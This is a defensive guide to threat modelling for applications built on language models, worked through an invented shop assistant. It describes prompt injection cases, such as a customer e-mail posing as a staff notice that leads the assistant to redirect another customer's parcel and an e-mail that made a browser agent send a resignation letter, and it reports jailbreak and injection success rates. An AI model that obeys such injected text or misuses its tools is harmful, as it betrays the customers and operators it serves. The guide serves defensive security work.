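# Threat modelling for software that uses language models: anticipating injection and logic attacks before they are reported

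## What threat modelling is and what a language model changes

Threat modelling is a structured exercise in which the people who build or run a system work out how someone could attack it, before anyone does. They draw a diagram of the system, look for what could go wrong, agree on a response to each problem, and record the results in a document called a threat model. The exercise takes the least effort at the design stage, when the team can remove a permission by changing the diagram, but teams also carry it out on software already in service.

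Threat modelling commonly follows four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job? *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) applies this Four Question Framework to software that calls a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

An invented online shop illustrates the questions. Its assistant reads customers' messages, looks up orders, keeps notes on customers, changes delivery addresses, sends e-mail and pays refunds of up to €100 without approval. The assistant is an agent, which is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is a function the model can call, such as the one that pays a refund. To answer the first question, the shop's team writes all of this down, including easily forgotten details such as who can add to the customer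 notes. To answer the second, it lists threats, such as a stranger redirecting someone else's parcel. For each threat, it then removes the feature, adds a control or records that it accepts the risk. Last, it checks the diagram against the running software and tests whether the controls work.

### Diagrams, trust boundaries and STRIDE

The usual drawing is a data-flow diagram, which shows the outside parties (a customer, a payment company), the programs that process data, the places that store it, and arrows for the data that moves between them. The team draws trust boundaries across the arrows to mark where data or requests pass between parties that it trusts to different degrees. A customer's message crosses a boundary when it enters the shop, because the shop doesn't control what customers write. Beginners tend to leave the boundaries out, although attacks from outside have to cross one.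 Shostack describes a trainee who rated a diagram from a language model "pretty good" when it had no trust boundaries.

Many teams answer the second question by going through the diagram with STRIDE, a mnemonic that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999 for six kinds of threat.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example from ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone poses as another person or program | A thief logs in with a stolen password |
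| Tampering | Someone changes data or code without permission | A buyer edits the price in a web form before submitting it |
| Repudiation | Someone denies an action and nobody can prove otherwise | An administrator deletes a record on a system that keeps no log |
| Information disclosure | Data reaches someone who should not see it | A customer alters the order number in a web address and reads a stranger's invoice |
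| Denial of service | Legitimate users lose access | Automated requests flood a login page until nobody else can log in |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains powers beyond their role | An ordinary account holder calls an administrator's function that never checks who is calling |

A single attack often falls under several letters. This does little harm, because a team uses the list to remind itself of possible threats at each arrow and box, and doesn't need to assign each threat to a single letter.

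### What a language model does to the method

The diagram is useful because, in ordinary software, code can enforce a rule at a trust boundary. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types a database command into a form field, and a badly written program passes it to the database, which executes it. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the customer's text separately, so the database engine never interprets the text as a command.

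Language models do not separate instructions from data as a database engine does. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C traces this difference to how the models work. A language model only predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from all the text so far.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent puts the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and every tool reply into a single context, with labels marking where each part begins. But the model processes labels and contents as one sequence, so text from an untrusted source can imitate text from a trusted one. Nothing outside the model's training makes it respect the labels.

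Suppose a customer e-mails the shop to ask why a parcel is late. Below the question, the customer adds a paragraph, formatted like a notice from the shop's technical staff, telling the assistant to save a corrected delivery address for a different order. To prepare an answer, the software gives the model a single text containing the shop's rules, the customer's order record, the notes and the e-mail. A clerk would probably notice that the "staff notice" came from the customer. The model computes a likely continuation of the whole text, and one likely continuation is a call to the address tool with the new address filled in. The tool confirms that the call comes from the assistant and saves the address, so another customer's parcel goes to the attacker.

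In STRIDE's terms, the e-mail spoofs a colleague, tampers with an order and gives an outsider staff privileges. These categories describe the damage, but a team that uses only them may never ask whether a paragraph in an e-mail can act as a command. Shostack proposes keeping STRIDE for the whole system and adding a second list for the part that contains the model. He also holds that data-flow diagrams need no new symbols for such systems, which seems right. The team can still draw the boundary between customer and shop, but it cannot draw one inside the model, so it has to treat the model's output as no more trustworthy than its least trusted input.

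Behaviour also varies from run to run. Models usually choose among likely continuations with some randomness, and small changes in the surrounding text change the probabilities. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack on ChatGPT, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that used an e-mail posing as a routine follow-up about a staff reorganisation. In testing, the attack worked half the time with one user request, so a tester who tried it once with that request had an even chance of missing the vulnerability.

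Such an error can do more harm when the model has the authority to act. A chatbot with no tools can at worst produce a bad answer, but the shop's assistant can move parcels and money. David C advises designers to imagine the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. In the shop's case, a stranger would have access to the address book and the outgoing mail, and could issue an unlimited number of €100 refunds. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its own authority on the attacker's behalf.

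### Injection, jailbreaks and logic attacks

The e-mail to the shop is a prompt injection: text from an attacker that a model follows as an instruction, against the wishes of its user or operator. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct such text, give a formal version. They write the model's input as

C = ⟨s, u, d⟩

where s is the operator's standing instructions, u the user's message and d the data the model reads, such as documents, web pages, tool replies and stored memories. The attacker adds some text x. In a direct injection x sits in u, and in an indirect injection it sits in d. The attacker looks for the x that makes the following as large as possible:

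Pr[the response R achieves the attacker's objective O]

The expression is a probability because the same input can produce different responses.

An injection is direct if a customer types the false staff notice into the shop's chat window, and indirect if the assistant fetches the same words from the shop's inbox. Indirect injection makes anyone whose text the model reads a possible attacker, and the person using the assistant need not do anything wrong. Sources define "prompt injection" differently. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* confines the term to attacks by a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, while TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI's system card for its GPT-5.6 models counts a user's own attempt to override higher-priority instructions as direct injection. Two published failure rates for "prompt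 injection" may therefore measure different things.

A jailbreak is an attack on the model's own safety training, meant to get content its developer trained it to refuse. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish jailbreaks from injections by whether there are operator or user instructions for the attacker to override. Forcing a support bot to recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, because models aren't trained to refuse shopping advice. Getting instructions for something dangerous from a model that has no operator's rules is only a jailbreak, and some attacks are both. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, also reports separate tests for the two. The difference matters to the shop because changing a delivery address is an everyday request, so a model that refuses every dangerous question may still redirect the parcel for an attacker.

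In a logic attack, someone reaches a forbidden result through operations the system permits, by exploiting a missing check or a flawed sequence of steps. The attacker does not need to deceive the model. Suppose a shop owes a customer €90 for a broken lamp, and the customer opens two conversations with its assistant. At the start of each, the software checks that the order qualifies for a refund and stores the answer. The customer then asks for the refund in both conversations, and the shop pays €180. Every message is true, so making the model immune to injection would not prevent the second payment. The flaw is that the software does not check again when it issues the refund. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate, the NCSC and agencies in the United States, Canada and New Zealand, describes this type of flaw, in which an attacker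 can exploit a stale "allow" decision because the system evaluates entitlements only once.

### Why injection can be contained but not eliminated

A better check at the point of payment permanently prevents the double refund. OpenAI and the NCSC both doubt, for different reasons, that injection will ever be fixed as completely.

David C argues that injection may never have a complete fix like the one parameterised queries gave SQL injection, because language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. Developers can train a model to prefer instructions from certain sources, mark passages as data, or run detectors over incoming text, but in his view these measures only add the distinction on top of the model. He recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and says that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. He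 also warns that better defaults against SQL injection, which dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, came only after a decade of compromised systems.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published two weeks later about the company's web browser, argues that injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", mainly because attackers will keep adapting, as fraudsters do. The company's post of March 2026 adds that the most effective real attacks had come to resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories, and that detecting them with a filter poses the same problem as detecting a lie. This second argument may well hold for longer than the first, because even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly could be led to a harmful action by a believable false statement in the data.

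Neither argument is a proof, and both authors hedge. OpenAI's admission carries some extra weight because the company sells the product in question.

Later publications report large improvements without withdrawing the judgement. The March post from OpenAI shifts the emphasis to design that limits the damage "even if some attacks succeed". OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), from July, describes an automated attacker used to train the company's newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of them, failed on only 0.05% of that attacker's direct injections, yet the company was still finding new threats that broke existing models. Indirect attacks succeeded more often, averaging 3.77% against Sol in OpenAI's tests, according to TechRepublic, which cautions that this is a rate for attempts in test environments and not an estimate of breaches in practice. In the August system card, Sol scored a perfect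 1.000 against injections in connectors, the links to outside services, but OpenAI built that test from known attacks.

An attack with a low success rate per attempt is also more likely to succeed if the attacker keeps trying. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) relayed a comparison in July in which one attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time and fifteen attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. Against Anthropic's Opus 5, fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The post nevertheless calls prevention impossible in the general case, a firmer claim than either OpenAI or the NCSC has made. Poireault's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) reported a more cautious warning in June from Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit body for software security, who called injection an "unresolved problem".

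The joint government guidance of May 2026 acknowledges that agents inherit the weaknesses of the models inside them and recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The news site DIGIT quotes NCSC advice that an agent is not ready for deployment if an organisation cannot "understand, monitor or contain" its actions. Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement in the field that injection can be contained but cannot practically be solved.

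### Three meanings of "new"

If injection will keep happening, a team wants to know which future attacks it can prepare for. The answer is hard to see because people use the word "new" for three different things. Here, an attack class means a group of attacks that share the property that determines which controls can stop them.

The most common case is a new instance of a known class, such as the false staff notice rewritten in another language, as a complaint or as a poem. David C points out that attackers have endless ways to rephrase, so he distrusts filters that block known bad phrases. Shostack compares the flow of reports to songs on a streaming service, where new ones appear constantly and genres help people make sense of them. The shop's team does not have to foresee the wording. If a customer's e-mail can never lead to a change in another customer's order, an attempt to make such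 a change fails however it is phrased.

A known class of attack can also reach the model by a new route. The shop might connect its assistant to a courier's tracking service, whose replies include a free-text remark that could contain an instruction, or an instruction might sit in the customer notes for a month before the assistant reads it. Damianakis and Psounis treat poisoned tool descriptions, poisoned memories and messages between agents as "new channels carrying familiar constructions". A limit on refunds works whatever the route, but a scanner on incoming e-mail would miss an instruction in the courier's remark. A team can find such routes without waiting for a report of an attack, by listing everything the model reads and who can write to each source.

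A class of attack is new if the existing kinds of control do not stop it, but companies use the phrase more loosely in announcements. In December 2025 OpenAI said its automated testing had found "a new class of prompt-injection attacks". In the demonstration it published, an e-mail led the browser's agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. This was an indirect injection, a type of attack that Greshake and colleagues had described in 2023. The "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks in the July post are harder to classify. They succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. They may count as a new class for a company that trains models, because resistance to them required training against them. The shop, however, does not train models, and its refund limit holds or fails regardless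 of how the attacker manipulated the model.

Prompt injection was a new class of attack when it was named in 2022. Security engineers had decades of experience with input that gets treated as commands, and their defence had always been to separate the two. A team that foresaw "some kind of injection" in early 2022 and planned the usual defence would have chosen the wrong control.

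## Choosing a method and running the exercise

Most published methods help a team answer the second of the four questions, "what can go wrong?", by giving it a list to work from. The lists differ in what they contain, how much work they take and which attacks they leave out. A team can combine several.

### STRIDE at each trust boundary

A team that already knows STRIDE can apply it to every boundary around the model. *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, by the security consultant GTKlondike, does this for a simple application. Its diagram has four parts: outside sources of text (users, web pages, e-mails), the model, the functions it can call, and the private data it can read. A trust boundary separates the model from each of the other three. GTKlondike fills in a table for each side of each boundary, with a row for each of the six STRIDE categories and columns for strengths and weaknesses.

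The exercise found seven weaknesses. The first was prompt injection, and another was that outsiders can steer the model's output, which a program might then execute without checking it. GTKlondike therefore applies the boundary between the model and the outside world in both directions. In the shop, the team has to examine the e-mails the assistant sends as well as those it receives, because an attacker could make it send customers a link to a fake payment page. The tables also showed that permission checks belong in the functions and data stores, which have to check each request because a model has no mechanism for authorisation.

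Most of the exercise's gaps follow from assumptions that GTKlondike wrote down at the start. The exercise ignored denial of service and treated ordinary application flaws as out of scope, which would exclude the shop's double refund. It also set aside poisoned training data for lack of real-world examples. Because the assumptions are written down, later readers can challenge them.

Larger diagrams take more work to analyse. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller firm's software that reads customers' e-mails and writes market reports for them. Its diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties, so asking all six STRIDE questions of every element would mean 276 questions. The paper also cites research by Scandariato and colleagues, who judged STRIDE relatively time-consuming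 and prone to missed threats. Its own analysis covers only the processes that use a language model and the data going in and out of them. That saves a great deal of time, but if the shop did the same, it would leave out the payment code, where the double refund happens.

### PHANTOM-B

PHANTOM-B, Shostack's list of threats for the part of the system that contains the model, has eight headings, one for each letter. He wrote it for teams that call a model, on their own hardware or through a provider, and left out threats that concern only those who train one.

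| Heading | A question the shop's team could ask |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Whose text can reach the assistant, and what could that text make it do? |
| Hallucination | What happens if the assistant invents a refund rule? |
| Anthropomorphization (treating software as a person) | Are we counting on the assistant to feel responsible for customers' money? |
| Non-explainability | Could staff explain to a customer why the assistant refused a refund? |
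| Training issues | Could errors or planted text in the training data affect its answers? |
| Over-reliance | Which of its actions does nobody check? |
| Missing security engineering | Has anyone reviewed the ordinary code, such as the refund function? |
| Biases | Does it handle complaints worse in some languages than in others? |

The third heading helps teams catch a common design mistake. A team writes "never refund an order twice" into the assistant's standing instructions and expects the assistant to obey as a conscientious employee would. Shostack points out that a model feels no guilt, and he wonders whether naming the forbidden act might make it more likely.

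A team that uses PHANTOM-B gets a list of specific threats but no defences. Shostack left defences out on purpose, because they change faster than the threats do and other publications cover them amply. Leaving them out suits the search for unreported attacks, because a team that sees a recommended control beside each threat can easily check that it has the control and move on without asking what else the threat could do. However, the team needs another source for the third question, what to do about the threats.

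In *Why PHANTOM-B?*, Shostack claims that a team can apply the method to any deployment in under an hour, and that he developed and validated it with large cloud companies and banks. He gives no data for either claim.

Four of the headings (hallucination, anthropomorphization, non-explainability and biases) mostly concern failures that need no attacker. They matter to the product, but discussing them takes up part of a short session. Logic attacks all fall under "missing security engineering", which Shostack calls a catch-all, and that heading wouldn't lead a team to the double refund. None of the headings refers to retained state, so a team would have to think of the customer notes on its own.

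### MAESTRO

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), published through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, presents MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome). The framework divides an agent system into seven layers and lists threats for each.

| Layer | What it contains | An example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | A hidden trigger in the model changes its behaviour |
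| 2. Data operations | Databases, document stores and search | Someone alters the customer notes |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The libraries used to build the agent | A library update contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and cloud accounts | An intruder steals the key to the payment service |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | The logs expose customers' addresses |
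| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that cut across every other layer, including security agents | A fraudster learns to evade the fraud-detection agent |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The applications, users and other agents around it | A false agent poses as the courier's |

The team sorts its system into the layers, goes through the threats to each one, looks for attacks that cross layers, rates likelihood and impact, plans responses, and implements and monitors them. Looking across layers probably helps most in finding unreported attacks, because the team has to follow consequences from one part of the system to the next. In Huang's example, an intruder gets in through the servers and plants data in an agent's store, which corrupts the model's next update.

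The layers include about fifty threats, but prompt injection isn't one of them. Huang names it only later, as the threat to a chatbot design that he calls "unconstrained conversational autonomy". Related entries such as "agent goal manipulation" might lead a team to it, but a team that followed the steps exactly could finish without asking whether the assistant would follow instructions in a customer's e-mail. The shop would also spend time on agent marketplaces and registries that it doesn't use.

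The effort required varies widely. The open-source project agentic-threat-modeling publishes a MAESTRO playbook with a 30-minute minimum version and a full ten-phase process. For the full process, the team has to list the system's components, data flows, trust zones, the controls at each crossing between zones, critical assets and possible attackers. Any careful threat model needs much of this work.

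### Whether STRIDE is enough for agents

Huang says that STRIDE is a good starting point but needs significant additions for agents. He thinks it lacks categories for attacks on machine learning, such as poisoned training data, and cannot easily represent an agent that acts unpredictably or interacts with other agents. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, by a consultant at the security firm Bishop Fox, objects that STRIDE assumes each element of the diagram has a fixed role, whereas an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. Shostack, by contrast, leaves STRIDE and the diagram as they are.

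All three keep STRIDE's categories in some form and vary mainly in what they add, so their practical differences are smaller than these statements suggest.

Bishop Fox uses the example of an agent that books business flights. In the simplest version, the agent only fetches records from an internal database, and STRIDE is enough because an ordinary program would face much the same threats. This holds only if nobody outside the company can write to those records. A free-text field in a supplier's entry could contain an instruction that an ordinary program would ignore but the agent might follow. In the second version, the agent also calls airlines' systems, so Bishop Fox uses MAESTRO and considers what happens if an airline's reply tells the agent to skip the approval step. To model how the agent fits into the wider company, Bishop Fox combines the two methods and adds the people involved and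 the trust boundaries between them.

The same article reports that some organisations start by treating their own agents as possible insider threats. This is much the same as David C's advice to imagine an attacker with direct access to the tools.

There is little evidence to settle the dispute. GTKlondike found prompt injection using only STRIDE but already knew about it, so the result shows that the threat fits into STRIDE's tables but not whether STRIDE would lead someone unfamiliar with the threat to find it. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues tested Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which uses a STRIDE-based approach to derive threats from a diagram, on a practice banking application with deliberate flaws (*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, 2026). The tool missed all ten weaknesses in the application's AI customer support. But such tools draw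 on a fixed library of threats, and people who apply STRIDE by hand can think of threats that the library lacks.

Shostack rates several methods, including his own, in a comparison table. He gives PHANTOM-B low effort to learn and to use, high marks for how distinct its threats are from one another, and low marks for detail. He rates MAESTRO's effort to learn as very high because, he says, it doesn't follow the Four Question Framework, which is also his. He did not evaluate how distinct or detailed MAESTRO's threats are. The table contains no measurements, so it is best read as the opinion of an experienced practitioner who has a method to promote.

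Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues made a more independent comparison, although of other methods. In June 2025, a year before PHANTOM-B, they searched the research literature and chose three methods for systems with generative AI, which they applied to the e-mail software. The methods found different threats and offered little help with supply chains or with security problems that arise from human behaviour. Seven of the firm's developers read a report on the results and gave their opinions. The researchers judged each method by how much of OWASP's list it covered, so a method would have earned no credit for finding an attack missing from that list.

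Because the results differ, it makes sense to use more than one list. For the shop, using STRIDE at each boundary and PHANTOM-B for the assistant covers most of the threats with little effort. MAESTRO's search across layers becomes more worthwhile if the shop later runs several agents that depend on each other.

### The OWASP lists and MITRE ATLAS

OWASP maintains separate lists for language-model applications in general and for agents. It released the current edition of the general list on 3 August 2026, with rankings informed by records of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the list for agents in December 2025.

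| Rank | Language-model applications, 2026 | Agentic applications, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain risks | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Memory and context poisoning |
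| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure inter-agent communication |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents |

The team looks for where each entry could apply in its own system, and the 2026 guide gives explanations, attack scenarios and possible controls. "Hidden context exposure", for instance, concerns the operator's standing instructions, tool descriptions and other text that users should not see. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP, relays the advice to assume that outsiders can discover this text and to keep passwords out of it. The shop's team would check the assistant's instructions and might find the key to the courier's service there.

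Both lists are quick to read, and the agentic one covers some threats that PHANTOM-B misses. Its "memory and context poisoning" entry prompts a team to check the customer notes. Neither list describes the double refund, though "tool misuse" comes close.

Both are also somewhat backward-looking. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say they designed the agentic entries to respond to risks that incidents had already revealed, and they name an incident for six of the ten. This is a good reason to trust that the entries matter, but it also means that an unreported attack gets onto the list only if it resembles a reported one.

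MITRE ATLAS, compiled by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, is a much larger catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. A tactic is what an attacker wants to achieve at a given stage, such as getting in or stealing data. A technique is a way of achieving it. A team can follow an imagined attacker from stage to stage and check which techniques would work against its system at each one. AWS's *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, recommends ATLAS and OWASP's general list as sources of ideas, and points to the ATLAS section on mitigations.

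ATLAS takes more work. Shostack rates it as high effort to learn and to use, and notes that most of its tactics overlap with ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for conventional attacks. A small team will probably get more from using ATLAS after the session, to check its results and find standard names for the threats it identified. ATLAS will not reveal attacks that depend on the shop's refund rules, because no general catalogue can contain those rules.

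A team that takes threats from a published list should still rate their severity itself. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems that use language models, scores the same kind of attack differently in different settings. For example, an attack that wastes a model's processing scored higher where the attacker needed no special privileges.

### Prompts and categories

Shostack intends PHANTOM-B's headings as prompts, so the team starts with a general threat and looks for specific instances of it in its own system. He warns that people may then find a real threat but struggle to decide which heading it belongs under. A team that instead uses a list as a set of categories sorts threats under the headings and considers a heading finished once it has an entry.

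Sorting threats into layers takes time, and even specialists don't always do it consistently. Bishop Fox puts an agent with too many permissions under MAESTRO's sixth layer in one example and under the fourth in another. The team should remove the surplus permissions whichever layer it chooses.

Ticking off categories does more damage when the aim is to find unreported attacks. Suppose the shop's record lists prompt injection with the note "e-mail scanner installed". The entry looks complete, so nobody has a reason to return to it when the shop connects the courier's tracking service, which the scanner doesn't cover. A team that treated the category as a question to ask at every arrow leading to the model would get different answers for the chat window, the inbox, the notes and the courier. An attack that fits none of the categories is even harder to notice, because a fully ticked sheet doesn't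 show that anything is missing.

In *Why PHANTOM-B?*, Shostack contrasts his own method with lists such as OWASP's, which he says cannot show a team how its specific system will fail. This is a little unfair, since a team can use OWASP's headings as prompts, as AWS recommends, and can just as easily use the eight letters of PHANTOM-B as a checklist.

It makes sense to work from prompts first and compare the result with the categories afterwards. A team that reads OWASP's examples at the start will probably spend the session finding those examples in its own system. At the end, an empty category may reveal that the team forgot something, and customers or auditors often want to know how a product fares against a familiar list.

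### A session for the shop

At AWS, a development team must have a threat model before it can begin the company's application security process. A "Security Guardian" supports the team, but AWS wants the people closest to building and running the application to own the document. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* likewise describes the work as a shared responsibility of engineering, product and design. The shop should invite the developers of the assistant and of the payment code, the person responsible for the product, someone with security experience to lead the discussion, and an employee who handles refunds. The refunds employee knows how customers already cheat, which the developers may not, and many logic attacks repeat frauds that existed before the software.

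The best time to run the exercise is after the team has decided which tools the assistant will have and before it gets access to them. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* advises teams to document data flows, trust boundaries and tool permissions during the design phase. At that stage, the shop could still have the assistant propose a change of address and other software save it.

AWS and Microsoft do not say in their accounts how long a session takes. Shostack's hour covers only the part with the model, and the MAESTRO playbook's 30 minutes is a bare minimum. For an assistant with a handful of tools, two meetings of about ninety minutes each seem realistic if someone draws the diagram beforehand. The first could cover the diagram and the threats, and the second could cover the responses.

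Microsoft advises starting with what the team wants to protect, including data, customers' trust and the integrity of the agent's actions. The team should also agree on what the system must never do. The shop's team might write that the assistant must never change an order for anyone except the customer who placed it, and that nobody may receive more than one refund for the same item. Such rules help the team anticipate attacks because it can write them without knowing of any attack. The team then looks for every way the system could break each rule.

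Next, the team corrects the diagram until it matches the software as it really works. It goes through the boundaries with STRIDE, then through the assistant with PHANTOM-B, and records each threat as it comes up. AWS uses a fixed sentence pattern for this, which names the source of the threat, what that source needs beforehand, what it can do, what follows and which assets suffer. Two entries for the shop might read:

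- Anyone who can e-mail the shop can have the assistant save a new address on another customer's order, which sends the parcel to a stranger and costs the shop the goods and the customer's trust.
- A customer with a valid claim can request a refund in two conversations at once, which makes the shop pay twice and costs it money.

AWS keeps the possible steps of an attack in a separate, optional list, so the team can add the courier's remarks or the customer notes later without rewriting the threat. A team that copied only AWS's sample statements could easily overlook indirect injection, because those statements start with someone using the public application, and an instruction hidden in a web page appears only among the sample steps.

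Besides the diagram, the threats and the responses, AWS wants the document to contain the business context, the main design decisions with the reasons for them, and the team's assumptions. The assumptions deserve particular care because later changes can make them false, and someone can notice this if they are written down. For example, "Only staff can write to the customer notes" may be true on the day of the session but false a month later, when a developer lets the assistant save its own summaries of what customers say.

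Microsoft judges success by whether the team identified risks early and paired them with clear, workable responses, so a long list of threats that nobody has acted on counts as a failure.

### Having a language model draft the list

A language model can produce a list of threats in minutes. *STRIDE GPT*, for example, reads a program's code, writes a STRIDE threat model and tags the threats with technique numbers from ATT&CK and ATLAS. The MAESTRO playbook has a similar mode in which the team describes its system, the model identifies threats and plans responses, and the team confirms them.

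Adamov and colleagues measured how many known flaws such a draft covers. They used two applications that their makers had filled with flaws for training purposes: AzureGoat, a cloud application with 7 known flaws, and VulnBank, the practice bank, with 63. The researchers gave diagrams and descriptions, without the lists of flaws, to Microsoft's tool and to ThreMoLIA, a tool of their own that uses OpenAI's GPT-5. An expert then counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable. The score was

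coverage = known flaws covered / all known flaws

ThreMoLIA covered all 7 flaws in AzureGoat and, at its best, 58 of the 63 in VulnBank. Its combined total was 65 of 70 (92.9%), compared with 39 of 70 (55.7%) for Microsoft's tool. ThreMoLIA also covered all 10 AI weaknesses in VulnBank.

The best figure, 58 flaws covered, makes the method look somewhat better than it is. With only a data-flow diagram of VulnBank, ThreMoLIA covered 46 flaws and missed 17, or 27%. One additional piece of documentation raised the number covered to 54, but with a further piece it was 52. The researchers reached 58 only by merging the results of those two configurations. As they acknowledge, they therefore compared the combined output of several runs with a single run of Microsoft's tool. The merged result does suggest that generating several drafts and combining them is an easy way to improve coverage.

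The study gives no false-alarm rate. ThreMoLIA removes threats that it classifies as invented, and the researchers accepted the rest as valid even where the application had no matching flaw, because there is no natural limit to how many threats a threat model can include. Under this scoring, a tool that listed every imaginable threat would get full marks, and the team would have to read them all. The researchers also built the tool themselves and tested it on only two applications. Both may have been in GPT-5's training data, a risk the researchers tried to reduce by changing the names.

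Other studies illustrate the errors. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) had five models assign threats to 5G mobile networks to STRIDE categories, and the highest accuracy was 72%. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) set a similar task with six threats and reported invented content, labels outside STRIDE and explanations that contradicted the label. Both experiments tested classifying threats, which matters less than finding them, but a model that misreads a threat may also propose the wrong response to it.

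Having one model check another's work helps only partly. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a system in which verifiers reject any threat that refers to a component the software doesn't have, and a human expert then flags false alarms. A panel of language models scored the results, but according to the paper, such a panel can share blind spots with the model that wrote the threats. All of these studies used models that their developers have since replaced, so current models may do better.

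The studies provide little evidence about unreported attacks. Security trainers already teach the kinds of flaws found in VulnBank, and a model trained on published text is likely to do best on attacks that people have written about. The shop's team should therefore make its own list of attacks before asking a model for several drafts, because seeing a draft first would narrow what people think of. Someone who knows the refund process has to read the model's drafts.

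The team also has to decide what it is willing to disclose. The MAESTRO playbook warns that its assisted mode sends everything the team enters, including architecture details and code excerpts, to the model's provider, Anthropic. It also tells users to download only the official copy, because altered copies may change the model's instructions or weaken the advice on defences.

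## Mapping what the model reads and what it can do

A data-flow diagram shows that the assistant reads order records, but usually not who typed the text in them. The team therefore needs a more detailed map of the part with the model. It can make one in five steps:

1. List every channel whose text reaches the model.
2. For each channel, write down who can put text into it.
3. List every action the model can cause.
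4. For each action, write down whose authority it uses.
5. List what the agent keeps between tasks and who can influence it.

The team then pairs each channel with each action and asks what would happen if text in that channel caused that action. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, similarly recommends tracing the path from low-trust input to a consequential action, then finding the independent boundary that limits the effect, such as a spending limit in the payment code.

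### The shop's channels and actions

The shop's assistant has seven channels.

| Channel | Who can put text into it |
|---|---|
| E-mail body | Anyone who knows the shop's address |
| Attachment | Anyone who knows the shop's address |
| Web form, including the chat window | Anyone who visits the site |
| Free-text field in the order record | Anyone who places an order |
| Help article | Two members of staff |
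| Stored customer notes | Staff and the assistant itself |
| Courier's reply | The courier, its drivers, and recipients who leave delivery instructions |

The right-hand column should name people wherever possible. For the order record, "the buyer" is a better entry than "the order database", because the buyer wrote the "delivery instructions" that the database stores.

The assistant can take five actions.

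| Action | The most it can do before anyone else decides | Authority it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Retrieve any customer's name, address and purchases | The shop's database account |
| Change an address | Divert any parcel that has not left the warehouse | The shop's database account |
| Refund | Pay out up to €100, any number of times | The shop's account with the payment company |
| Send e-mail | Write to anyone in the shop's name | The shop's mailbox |
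| Write a note | Add text to any customer's notes | The shop's database account |

The middle column uses what OpenAI calls the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. By this measure, the effect of a changed address is that the shop loses a parcel, because the warehouse prints the label automatically and nobody looks at the address again.

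The assistant performs every action with the shop's authority rather than the customer's, which makes it a possible confused deputy. The database receives a valid request from the assistant but has no way to determine which customer it is for. OpenAI's guide recommends that each request for access establish on whose behalf the agent is acting and how another system can verify that. When a request arrives by e-mail, the shop can identify the customer only by the sender's address, which is easy to forge.

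The fifth step changes how much the team should trust the customer notes. If the assistant saves summaries of its conversations, a stranger can get text into the notes by sending an e-mail, and the resulting note looks like one of the shop's own records. A note is model output, so the team should trust it no more than the least trusted text the assistant had read when writing it.

### From 35 pairs to a ranked list

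Seven channels and five actions make 35 pairs. The team can strike out a pair if everyone who can write to the channel is already allowed to perform the action, or if the action harms nobody by itself. The reason must be a fact about permissions or code, not a prediction about the model such as "The assistant would ignore such a request."

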